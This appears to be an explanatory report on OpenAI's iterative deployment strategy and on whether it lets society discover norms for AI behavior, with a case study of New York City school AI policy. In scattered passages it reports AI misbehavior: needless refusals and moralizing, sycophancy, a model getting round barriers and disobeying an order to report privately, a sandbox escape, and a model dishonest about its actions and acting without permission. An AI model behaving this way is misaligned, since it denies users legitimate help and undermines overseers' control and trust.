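# Iterative deployment as a way for society to discover norms for AI behavior

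## What iterative deployment is and where it came from

*Entrepreneur* magazine reported that users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT complained that it assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI replaced the model responsible, GPT-5.2 Instant, with one that moralizes less and uses fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that the new model directly reflects user feedback.

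Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successive AI systems to the public and changing each one, and the next, based on how people use it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described it as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" while helping society adjust. Any developer (a company that trains an AI system and can change its behavior) could work this way.

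Staged release is a narrower practice in which a developer gives one system to progressively larger groups and checks for trouble before each expansion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places it among six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and describes the time between stages as time to watch for misuse and study possible harms. A staged release ends when everyone has the system or the developer stops, whereas iterative deployment has no last step, and much of the learning happens after the public has the system. Iterative deployment also depends on the developer keeping control, because once people download a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model does), the developer cannot revise their copies. A company can combine the two practices, as OpenAI does when it tries a new version of ChatGPT on a small number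 of users before giving it to everyone.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI came to iterative deployment through its decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model it announced on February 14, 2019. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It released a model about 8% of the size instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and hoped the delay would give AI researchers time to discuss the implications.

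In May OpenAI adopted a plan to release the rest in steps, which it called staged release. MIT Technology Review reported this as a revision of the company's earlier stance. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research.

By August, when OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model could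 gain only a limited amount of time.

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) confirms that the full model came out on November 5, 2019. OpenAI's reasoning for this last step illustrates a check before a wider release. Readers in the Cornell study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

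OpenAI picked the partners and made the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the staged release as an attempt to buy time, including time for society to get used to such models, but argues that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access. It notes that auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. The norms under discussion in 2019 concerned what researchers should publish. Hardly anyone was asking how GPT-2 should treat its users, since it only continued text.

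With GPT-3, a much more capable successor, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access. From June 11, 2020, approved customers could send text to the model on OpenAI's servers through an application programming interface (API) and build products on it. OpenAI reviewed each product before it went live and could cut off customers who abused the model (OpenAI, 2020). The company gave revenue as one reason, and another was that nobody can take back an open release that turns out to have harmful uses. OpenAI widened access as its confidence grew, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported.

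This period produced the clearest early case of a developer learning from use what it had failed to predict. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff found hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. The company had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it thought long misleading articles were the danger. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts could be the greater risk.

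ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, free to use and built for conversation. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as the latest step in iterative deployment and asked users to report bad answers, with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It reached a million users in five days. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted reporting that employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

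That changed who had contact with the technology, meaning first-hand experience of a released system or of its effects on oneself. GPT-3's users had mostly been researchers and businesses building applications. Now ordinary people were asking ChatGPT about their code and homework, and before long about their personal lives. This personal use somewhat surprised OpenAI. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists as one of the company's biggest lessons how many people had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, which the company had seen much less of a year before.

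### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI has given more than one account of how iterative deployment began. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in early 2025, ties the caution over GPT-2 to the company's earlier belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do cognitive work at least as well as a person) would arrive in a sudden jump. The post explains that anyone who expects such a jump will treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and iterative deployment is part of that newer view.

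Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said "None of it" rested on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried that the new version of this history seemed to set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

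The documents support Brundage's account of the motive. The February 2019 announcement gives the dangers as spam, impersonation and fake news, not AGI. In a March 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI still described GPT-2 as an experiment in staged release that ended in full publication once no significant misuse had appeared. Brundage is not a neutral witness, since he co-wrote the 2019 announcement, but OpenAI's comment agrees with his account and predates it by a year.

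The 2025 version has some basis, though. Other organizations had released larger models by November 2019, but OpenAI continued its staged release to give the field a complete test case that developers of more powerful models could learn from. So some of the caution was practice for later systems. But OpenAI could practice for later systems while expecting them to arrive gradually, and nothing in the 2019 posts suggests that it expected otherwise.

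Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since taken a position between the two. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the worry about GPT-2 was obviously "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". He thus agrees with Brundage about where iterative deployment came from, and with the 2025 post that the caution was misplaced. The second claim is harder to check than Altman allows. The public had only smaller versions of GPT-2 until November 2019, so the absence of visible misuse before then is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. The years since, when anyone could download the full model, are better evidence, but they followed nine months of study and warning.

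This disagreement affects whether iterative deployment includes holding a system back while people study it. If the GPT-2 release was an example of the strategy, then it does, and outsiders can have some influence before the general public is exposed to the system. If the release was a mistake that OpenAI has outgrown, then OpenAI releases a system first and the public reacts to something already in place.

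### What the strategy is supposed to do

OpenAI's statements attribute three benefits to iterative deployment, often together: the developer learns about safety, society gets time to adapt, and people work out what they want from AI. The GPT-3 episode is decent evidence for the first. It has little bearing on the other two, since OpenAI's staff learned about medical spam by watching their own customers, and the public had no part in deciding what to do about it. Society can also adapt to something it never wanted, as when people adapt to machine-written text by growing suspicious of everything they read online.

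OpenAI describes the idea that people work out what they want more vaguely than the rest. In 2022 it called first-hand experience of its systems invaluable for understanding their implications. In 2023 it added that such experience had brought various groups into the conversation about adopting AI more effectively than if they had never used it. The 2025 safety post gives three reasons for iterative deployment, the third being to put the benefits of AI into people's hands, but it doesn't list working out what people want. Altman goes furthest, writing that society has to contend with each level of capability, understand it, integrate it and "figure out the best path forward together", and that society and technology "co-evolve".

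The rest of this report is about this last claim. It is the most ambitious of the three because it concerns the authority of the result as well as its safety. When a company says that society has worked out how AI should behave, it is making a claim about who decided, whereas a company that has learned how to prevent spam can simply say that its product works better.

### Behavior norms, use norms and the loop

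On this account, people would be working out a set of norms, or shared expectations. Behavior norms cover how an AI system ought to act, for example that it should not flatter. Use norms cover how people ought to use AI, for example that authors should disclose that they used it.

Behavior norms and use norms differ in who has to comply. OpenAI can make ChatGPT less flattering for all its users within days, and did so in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It has no comparable way to make authors disclose anything. Disclosure depends on editors, teachers and employers, and on ordinary disapproval. Use norms are therefore easier to observe independently of any AI company. There is always a risk of confusing a behavior norm with a system's default behavior, which is what it does when neither the user nor a business customer has asked for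 anything different. The norm is what people expect of the system, and this can differ from the default, as it would if every chatbot on the market flattered its users while most of those users thought it shouldn't.

Before the April 2025 case, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as changing with community feedback and new cases. The public reaction that April helped to show that OpenAI had broken its own rule, but it is much less clear whether anyone discovered a norm that week.

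The claimed process runs in a loop: release, contact, reaction, signal, choice of revision, new release. The replacement of GPT-5.2 Instant shows each part. After OpenAI released the model, some users reacted by complaining on Reddit, and some of them cancelled their subscriptions. A reaction can influence the developer only if it produces a signal the company can read or count, such as a thumbs-down, a lost subscription or a post that an employee happens to see. People who were mildly annoyed, or who liked being told to breathe, sent no signal if they told nobody.

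Then OpenAI had to choose a revision, which is a change to a released system's behavior or to its written rules. One way to make such a change is to train with reward signals, which are scores for a model's answers. The model produces several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so somebody has to decide what earns a high score. The March 2026 revision changed more than tone. In OpenAI's own before-and-after example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model declines to help with accurately hitting a real target and offers the general physics instead, while the new one asks for the distance and the weight of the arrow. OpenAI said it had heard complaints about both needless refusals and preachiness. It addressed both in one release, and it was up to the company to decide how much caution to give up.

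Nine weeks later, on May 5, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant ChatGPT's default model, with more personalization and fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paying users could keep the March model for three months.

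## OpenAI's argument for learning through early release

OpenAI has never set out its case for early release step by step. The fullest version is a few paragraphs of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. Later statements repeat some parts of it and drop others. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. AI progresses gradually enough that one system can teach people about the next. OpenAI put this most directly in its 2025 safety post: the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.
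2. Planning without experience fails. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult".
3. People need experience of AI to know what they want from it. The February 2023 post has people experiencing the benefits and downsides for themselves and collectively figuring out what they want.
4. The stakes are still low. The same sentence of that post ends "while the stakes are relatively low".
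5. Mistakes can be corrected. In 2023 OpenAI wanted a tight loop of fast learning and careful iteration, and in April 2026 Altman promised that the company would "learn quickly and course-correct".

OpenAI concludes that a developer should release systems early and keep releasing them, so that society and AI change together. The argument depends on the claim about what people want, because without it OpenAI has no grounds for saying that society worked anything out. It also depends on the stakes being low, since it's hard to see why anyone should otherwise let the public learn by trial and error.

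### How the wording changed

In 2023, OpenAI hoped to bring about a gradual transition, which it called better than a sudden one, and gave early release as a way to do so. It also warned that AI able to speed up its own development could make the final stages go quickly. This argument left open the possibility that early release would fail to make the transition gradual. By 2025, OpenAI took gradual progress for granted and based its case for release on it, writing that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added at the end of the 2025 post that it might be wrong about how progress will unfold.

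OpenAI also changed how it described the public's role in deciding what they want from AI. In April 2023 it wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from the same year, went further and proposed that people around the world decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, though OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Three years later, Altman described society as contending with each level of capability. This wording implies that people already have the technology, whereas people still working out what they want might decide against having it. Altman still calls for democratic decisions about AI, but under a separate principle from "Resilience", where he places iterative deployment.

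OpenAI then began using "resilience" as its main word for society's part. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) defined it as the organizations, systems and individuals that let a society anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They gave the example of cars, which became broadly beneficial once societies had seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba used older technologies as examples. In *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out*, he told the journalist Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and said the same of electricity. Heath took the word "resilience" to mean that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable.

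That reading is a little unfair to the car example, since traffic laws are rules that societies imposed on drivers and manufacturers, but it fits the remark about fire well. The fire analogy also fails for behavior norms, because fire has no manufacturer who can quickly change how it behaves. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and better tools for people who defend computer systems. These would all help people survive a bad outcome, but they don't address how a chatbot should treat its users.

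### What one system teaches about the next

OpenAI failed to foresee how people would misuse GPT-3, which supports the claim that planning alone fails. More recent evidence also supports this claim, but it shows that developers can get the experience they need from sources other than the public.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had mostly stopped when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the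 earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment. It is a good example of learning from use, but it stretches the term, since OpenAI could have learned the same things without anyone outside the company using the model.

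The company also stopped a public release in September 2026, again after finding faults in the model before the public used it. Pearl (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was due out in October but had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

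Both cases also suggest that lessons don't carry over smoothly from one model to the next. Experience with models that gave up at a barrier was little help in predicting the behavior of a model that didn't, and GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse in two areas. OpenAI acknowledged the general point in 2025, when it described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Overall capability can therefore improve continuously while a particular behavior appears, disappears or gets worse between one model and the next.

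Developers can learn some things only from public use. Staff are unlikely to find out what a spammer will try, because they don't share a spammer's motives, and a few hundred testers don't reproduce the range of moods and circumstances in which people use ChatGPT. These limits justify widening access at some point, but only after the developer has learned what it can from a smaller group.

### Whether people learn what they want by using AI

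The claim that people need experience is convincing when it comes to a chatbot's manner. Hardly anyone in 2022 would have thought to ask for a rule against chatbots telling users to take a breath. Users discovered that they disliked this when GPT-5.2 Instant did it to them.

The argument for learning through early release is less convincing for effects that are slow or that fall on someone other than the user. A user can tell within a minute that a chatbot is preachy, but she can't tell from her own experience whether a year of its advice has made her worse at making decisions. A teacher who grades machine-written essays learns something about AI that the students who submitted them do not. People can also form some preferences without any experience, such as objecting to voice-cloning fraud before they have lost money to it.

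Another difficulty is that experience may change people's standards as well as inform their judgment. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for two years may have come to want flattery. In its statements, OpenAI treats what people want as something to discover, and doesn't consider that its product may have helped shape it.

### Low stakes and correctable mistakes

OpenAI's claim about low stakes could only be temporary, because the company was releasing systems to prepare for more dangerous ones. By 2025 OpenAI was writing that the stakes grow as AI becomes more powerful, and it described possible failures from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Altman's April 2026 principles repeat much of the 2023 argument but omit the wording about low stakes.

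Events that summer made those words hard to apply. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for judging dangerous capabilities.

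The stakes differ by behavior, as a defender of early release could point out. Getting a chatbot's tone wrong for a month is a small matter, unlike getting its hacking ability wrong. But both come in the same model, so a company that releases a system to learn which tone people like also releases the system's other abilities and relies on safeguards to hold them back. In 2025, OpenAI listed some alternatives for models whose risks outweigh their benefits: restricting them to constrained environments or trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. Each would reduce the danger but also shrink the public that is supposed to be learning, so the riskier the system, the less society as a whole can take part.

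The claim that mistakes can be corrected doesn't distinguish between correcting a model and undoing its effects. OpenAI can withdraw a version of ChatGPT in days, but it can't undo what people have already done with the advice. A small, harmless example occurred even in OpenAI's limited internal trial in 2026. The model had orders to report a result privately but posted it on a public website where people were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other competitors had already seen it and went on to use the method in their own entries.

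Correction also depends on someone noticing the problem. Users notice a rude answer at once, but if a default behavior slowly makes them less willing to check facts for themselves, they may never complain, and the developer may not know there is anything to correct.

### Whether society can respond between releases

Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, says that iteration suits small, frequent changes, and he doubts that AI releases fit that description. Software engineers like small changes because when something breaks, they know what caused it and can undo it. OpenAI's March 2026 revision changed both ChatGPT's tone and its refusals, which made the cause of users' reactions harder to identify, since someone who liked the new model might have been approving of either change.

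Releases have become frequent. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on November 18, 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that month. Users can respond within two weeks, because a complaint takes five minutes to make. A research group that wants to measure how a model affects its users' judgment needs months, and a legislature may need years. By the time such findings arrive, the company has replaced the model they describe. Frequent releases therefore draw reactions from society, but mainly from the people who react fastest, about the things that are easiest to notice.

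Altman concedes that society and technology need time to change together, but he doesn't say how much. The pauses that developers have announced so far serve other purposes. In late November 2026, on the same day that OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei's main reasons for the delay were the model's security and the quality of its alignment. Those are good reasons to wait, but a school needs at least a term to see how a model affects its pupils.

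*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case on the other side. It separates the invention of AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products, and argues that only invention is moving at the speed people worry about. Adoption is slower because organizations have to change how they work. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If they are right, the number of models released in an autumn is a poor measure of how much life has changed, and institutions have longer to adapt than the release dates suggest.

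OpenAI has relied on a similar picture. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company observed that computers had learned to converse and that daily life had mostly carried on. It then described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" that gives people a chance to adapt, and ordinary policy should work. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen, society struggles to adapt in the normal way, and typical regulation can't be expected to do much either. OpenAI did not choose between them, but it is preparing for the second, and the social half of its argument for early release works only if the first is right.

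Slow adoption also helps the argument less than it seems to. It gives use norms, such as an employer's rules about AI at work, time to develop as organizations take up the tools. But OpenAI can change a default for all its users within days, without waiting for organizations to adapt, so the relevant speed for behavior norms is much closer to the speed of release.

Slow adoption is also a problem for OpenAI's argument, because Altman's version has society understanding and integrating each level of capability in turn. OpenAI described the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense", with most of the world still thinking of AI as chatbots and better search. If so, people are still using AI in older, easier ways when the next level of capability arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they want society to have time and don't need it to approve each step.

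Time also does not produce adaptation unless somebody uses it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies to a writer who agrees that the economy so far looks as it would if AI were a normal technology, but thinks AI's risks justify "extraordinary" government responses, including limits on what companies may release. The essay argues for resilience instead, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

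### The condition OpenAI set for changing course

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift at some point, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms it listed were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up an unsafe race. It did not say how it would measure this balance, and it named nobody outside the company who would judge it.

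OpenAI has at times acted as though the balance might have shifted, though it has not announced that it has. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions concerned particular models, and OpenAI kept its general plan of releasing and revising.

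David Robinson, who had worked on the transparency of OpenAI's safety efforts, thought this plan was the problem. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI depends heavily on releasing new systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear, according to 中新经纬's *OpenAI又走一位安全关键人物* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's. In the report's headline, he calls for running such a company like a nuclear power plant. OpenAI had itself named nuclear power in 2025 as a model for stacking several layers of protection, but it did not borrow the requirement that operators satisfy a regulator before switching on a reactor.

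On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

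The 2026 proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under its 2023 condition, OpenAI would keep deploying until the harms outweighed the benefits. Under the new principles, a developer must stop at a threshold until it has shown that continuing is safe. This is close to what Miles Brundage wanted when he complained that OpenAI was asking worried people for overwhelming evidence of danger. In its 2023 post, OpenAI already expected AI companies to need to slow down together at critical junctures, but only in the distant future.

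The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, since Constantin notes that OpenAI does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. Still, the company says it has acted, pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage. The proposal is better described as a limit that nobody has yet specified.

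Improvements in a model's perplexity offer little evidence about behavior norms, because the model could become more or less flattering as its perplexity improves. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 it also wanted society to decide how models should behave by default. It still has no mechanism for society to make either decision.

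### Release as an experiment without consent

Even if all five premises are true, early release might still wrong someone. A developer that releases a system to find out what it does to people is running an experiment, and most of the people in it never agreed to take part. Linnet Taylor, a data governance researcher at Tilburg University; Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, have all raised this objection.

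OpenAI's own description of early release sounds like a description of an experiment. The company says it treats safety as a science and must test systems in the real world. In 2023 it added that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it. Users have at least accepted terms of service, though few people would call that informed consent in a hospital. Early release also affects people who haven't agreed to anything, such as a teacher who receives machine-written essays or a job applicant whose letter is sorted by an employer's chatbot. By OpenAI's own standard, they should have a significant say too, as should everyone affected.

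Asking for individual consent would prove too much, however. Nobody could introduce a car, a vaccine program or a new kind of bank account if every person it might affect had to sign a form. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, starts from this difficulty in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, published in 2016. He regards the introduction of any technology with which society has little experience as a social experiment, and asks what would make such an experiment responsible. His 16 conditions fall into four groups:

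- **Avoiding harm.** The experimenter has no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits, monitors them while respecting privacy, and is able and willing to adapt or stop. It contains the risks as far as is reasonable, scales up deliberately, avoids locking society into the technology and does not undermine society's resilience.
- **Doing good.** It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
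- **Respecting autonomy.** The people involved know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- **Justice.** Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it. Hazards and benefits fall fairly, and harm is reversible or, if it isn't, the victims receive compensation.

OpenAI does best on willingness to stop. It has paused models, cancelled one and withdrawn a sycophantic update. It also scales up with some care, testing new versions with a few users first. In 2023 it reported spending more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. The expectation of social benefit is also reasonable.

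The requirement that there be no other way to learn is harder to meet. OpenAI's internal trial shows that a developer can discover some failures without involving the public, so each public release needs an argument that nothing more can be learned from smaller trials. OpenAI's responsibilities are also less clear than van de Poel would like. In February 2023, OpenAI thought it important that companies like it submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. This improves monitoring, though OpenAI still decides whether to stop.

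The practice does worst on autonomy. Users know they are using ChatGPT, but may not know that OpenAI is comparing their version with another. They can influence the experiment by complaining, but OpenAI decides how much weight to give their complaints. They can also leave, as some did over GPT-5.2 Instant, but the job applicant can't. The closest thing to approval by a democratically legitimate body is the government's request about GPT-5.6, which concerned security, not how the model should treat people.

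On justice, OpenAI began the experiment before its protection for children was ready. In April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, but was still "looking into verification options". Overall, OpenAI meets the conditions van de Poel sets fairly well when it can do so alone, but does poorly on those that would require giving someone else power over the experiment.

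Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, has a serious answer to the consent objection. She developed it after the 2014 outcry over Facebook, which had altered the posts that about 689,000 users saw for a week to test whether emotions spread through the site. Few people object when a company changes its product on a hunch, but people feel like guinea pigs when it runs an A/B test, giving two versions to different groups and comparing the results. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion. She argues that if a company may give the untested version to everybody, it can't be worse to give it to half of them and find out whether it does harm.

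Meyer and her colleagues then tested whether people think this way. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019, they described either an institution imposing a policy on everyone or an experiment comparing two such policies. In one example, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist can print it on their badges or hang it on the wall. People often rated the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either option, even when they objected to neither option. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disputed how general this is. In their 2020 study of corporate experiments, people found an experiment about as acceptable as the worse of its two policies, which suggests that they objected to the policy rather than to testing.

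Meyer's argument is sound for the cases she has in mind, and it supports part of what OpenAI does. If the company is going to change ChatGPT's tone anyway, comparing two tones on a fraction of users is better than guessing, and asking for signed consent forms would only lead the company to guess instead.

But her argument assumes that people will get one version or the other. That is true when a company revises a system already in use. Before the first release of a new capability, the company could also wait, which is usually what people who object to the experiment want. Her argument is also a reason to criticize iterative deployment as OpenAI often practices it. A company that moves all its users to a new model and watches for complaints has no comparison group, so it imposes an untested choice on everyone and learns less than it would from an experiment. Even when a company does run an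 A/B test, the test includes only people who use the product, so no one measures what happens to the teacher or the job applicant.

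## Rules that people and institutions have made after contact with AI

A teacher who receives machine-written essays isn't part of OpenAI's A/B tests, but her school can make rules about AI. Journals that receive machine-written papers and courts that receive machine-written briefs can do the same. These rules are the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that people work out what they want from AI by experiencing it, because institutions wrote them down, gave reasons for them and sometimes revised them after seeing how they worked.

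### New York City's schools

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within about a month of its release, at schools' request, according to Government Technology. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, a spokesperson said that the chatbot might harm learning, that its content might be unsafe or wrong, and that quick answers don't build critical thinking. The block covered only the department's own devices and networks, so students could still use ChatGPT at home. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, called the block counterproductive. He said people had once feared Google in the same way, and that ChatGPT was a threat only if school was about collecting points.

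The department lifted the block in May 2023. David Banks, then the chancellor, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, though he still thought the early caution was justified. He had talked to technology executives and, more importantly in his view, to teachers already using the tool. At one middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched the accuracy of its answers, while their teachers tried using it to plan lessons and grade papers.

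This fits OpenAI's account well. The department made a rule based on its fears, some teachers tried the tool anyway, and the department changed the rule within six months because of what those teachers found. However, Banks gave examples of teachers using ChatGPT but no data on whether anyone learned more.

Writing a replacement took much longer. The district announced an AI Policy Lab in October 2023 (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*) but did not publish its first guidelines until March 2026, almost three years after it lifted the block. New York City Public Schools (2026) quoted a parent representative who welcomed the guidance but said that "we as a community do not fully understand how it works". The district approved of AI for tasks such as brainstorming and translation but told teachers not to use it to determine a student's grade, which some teachers at the Queens school had been trying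 when Banks held the school up as an example.

Many parents wanted far more. Haimson began collecting signatures for *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* while Zohran Mamdani was still mayor-elect. In June 2026, 29 City Council members wrote a letter asking for an immediate pause. They complained that the draft guidance had no measures to address AI's risks to learning, basic skills or mental health (quoted in Fordham, 2026). According to Taitt's *No AI until high school*, the city told principals in July to stop buying software until it had a policy.

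On September 2, eight days before term, New York City Mayor Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool through eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the system, while up to 50,000 high school students may use five approved tools under a teacher's supervision. The city also bars companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade, and makes exceptions for students with disabilities and those still learning English. Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Los Angeles, the second-largest district, suspended AI on district devices for all its students the same day.

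### Whether New York learned anything

A skeptic could say that New York simply returned to its original position, and that it didn't need four years of contact with AI to see that a machine that writes essays might keep children from learning to write. Kamar Samuels, the current chancellor, said that children learn by working through hard problems and that no chatbot can do this for them. The department had said much the same five weeks after ChatGPT's release.

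In 2022 the department blocked one website for everybody, whereas the city's 2026 rule distinguished between younger and older students, between planning a lesson and grading one, and between a translation app and a companion chatbot. The city also ordered schools to switch off the AI features in more than 38 programs they already used, including a reading tutor. A block on ChatGPT would not have affected those features. The department could hardly have written these distinctions in December 2022, because some of them concern products and uses that schools encountered only later.

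Some of these rules came from first-hand experience that people had not asked for. In the NYC Mayor's Office transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), council member Lincoln Restler says he received dozens of complaints the previous year from parents whose children were talking to an AI program to learn to read. He says the school's parents, teachers and principal all opposed the program, but a faction in the education department was pushing it. The families complained and eventually won, but their children had to use the program in the meantime.

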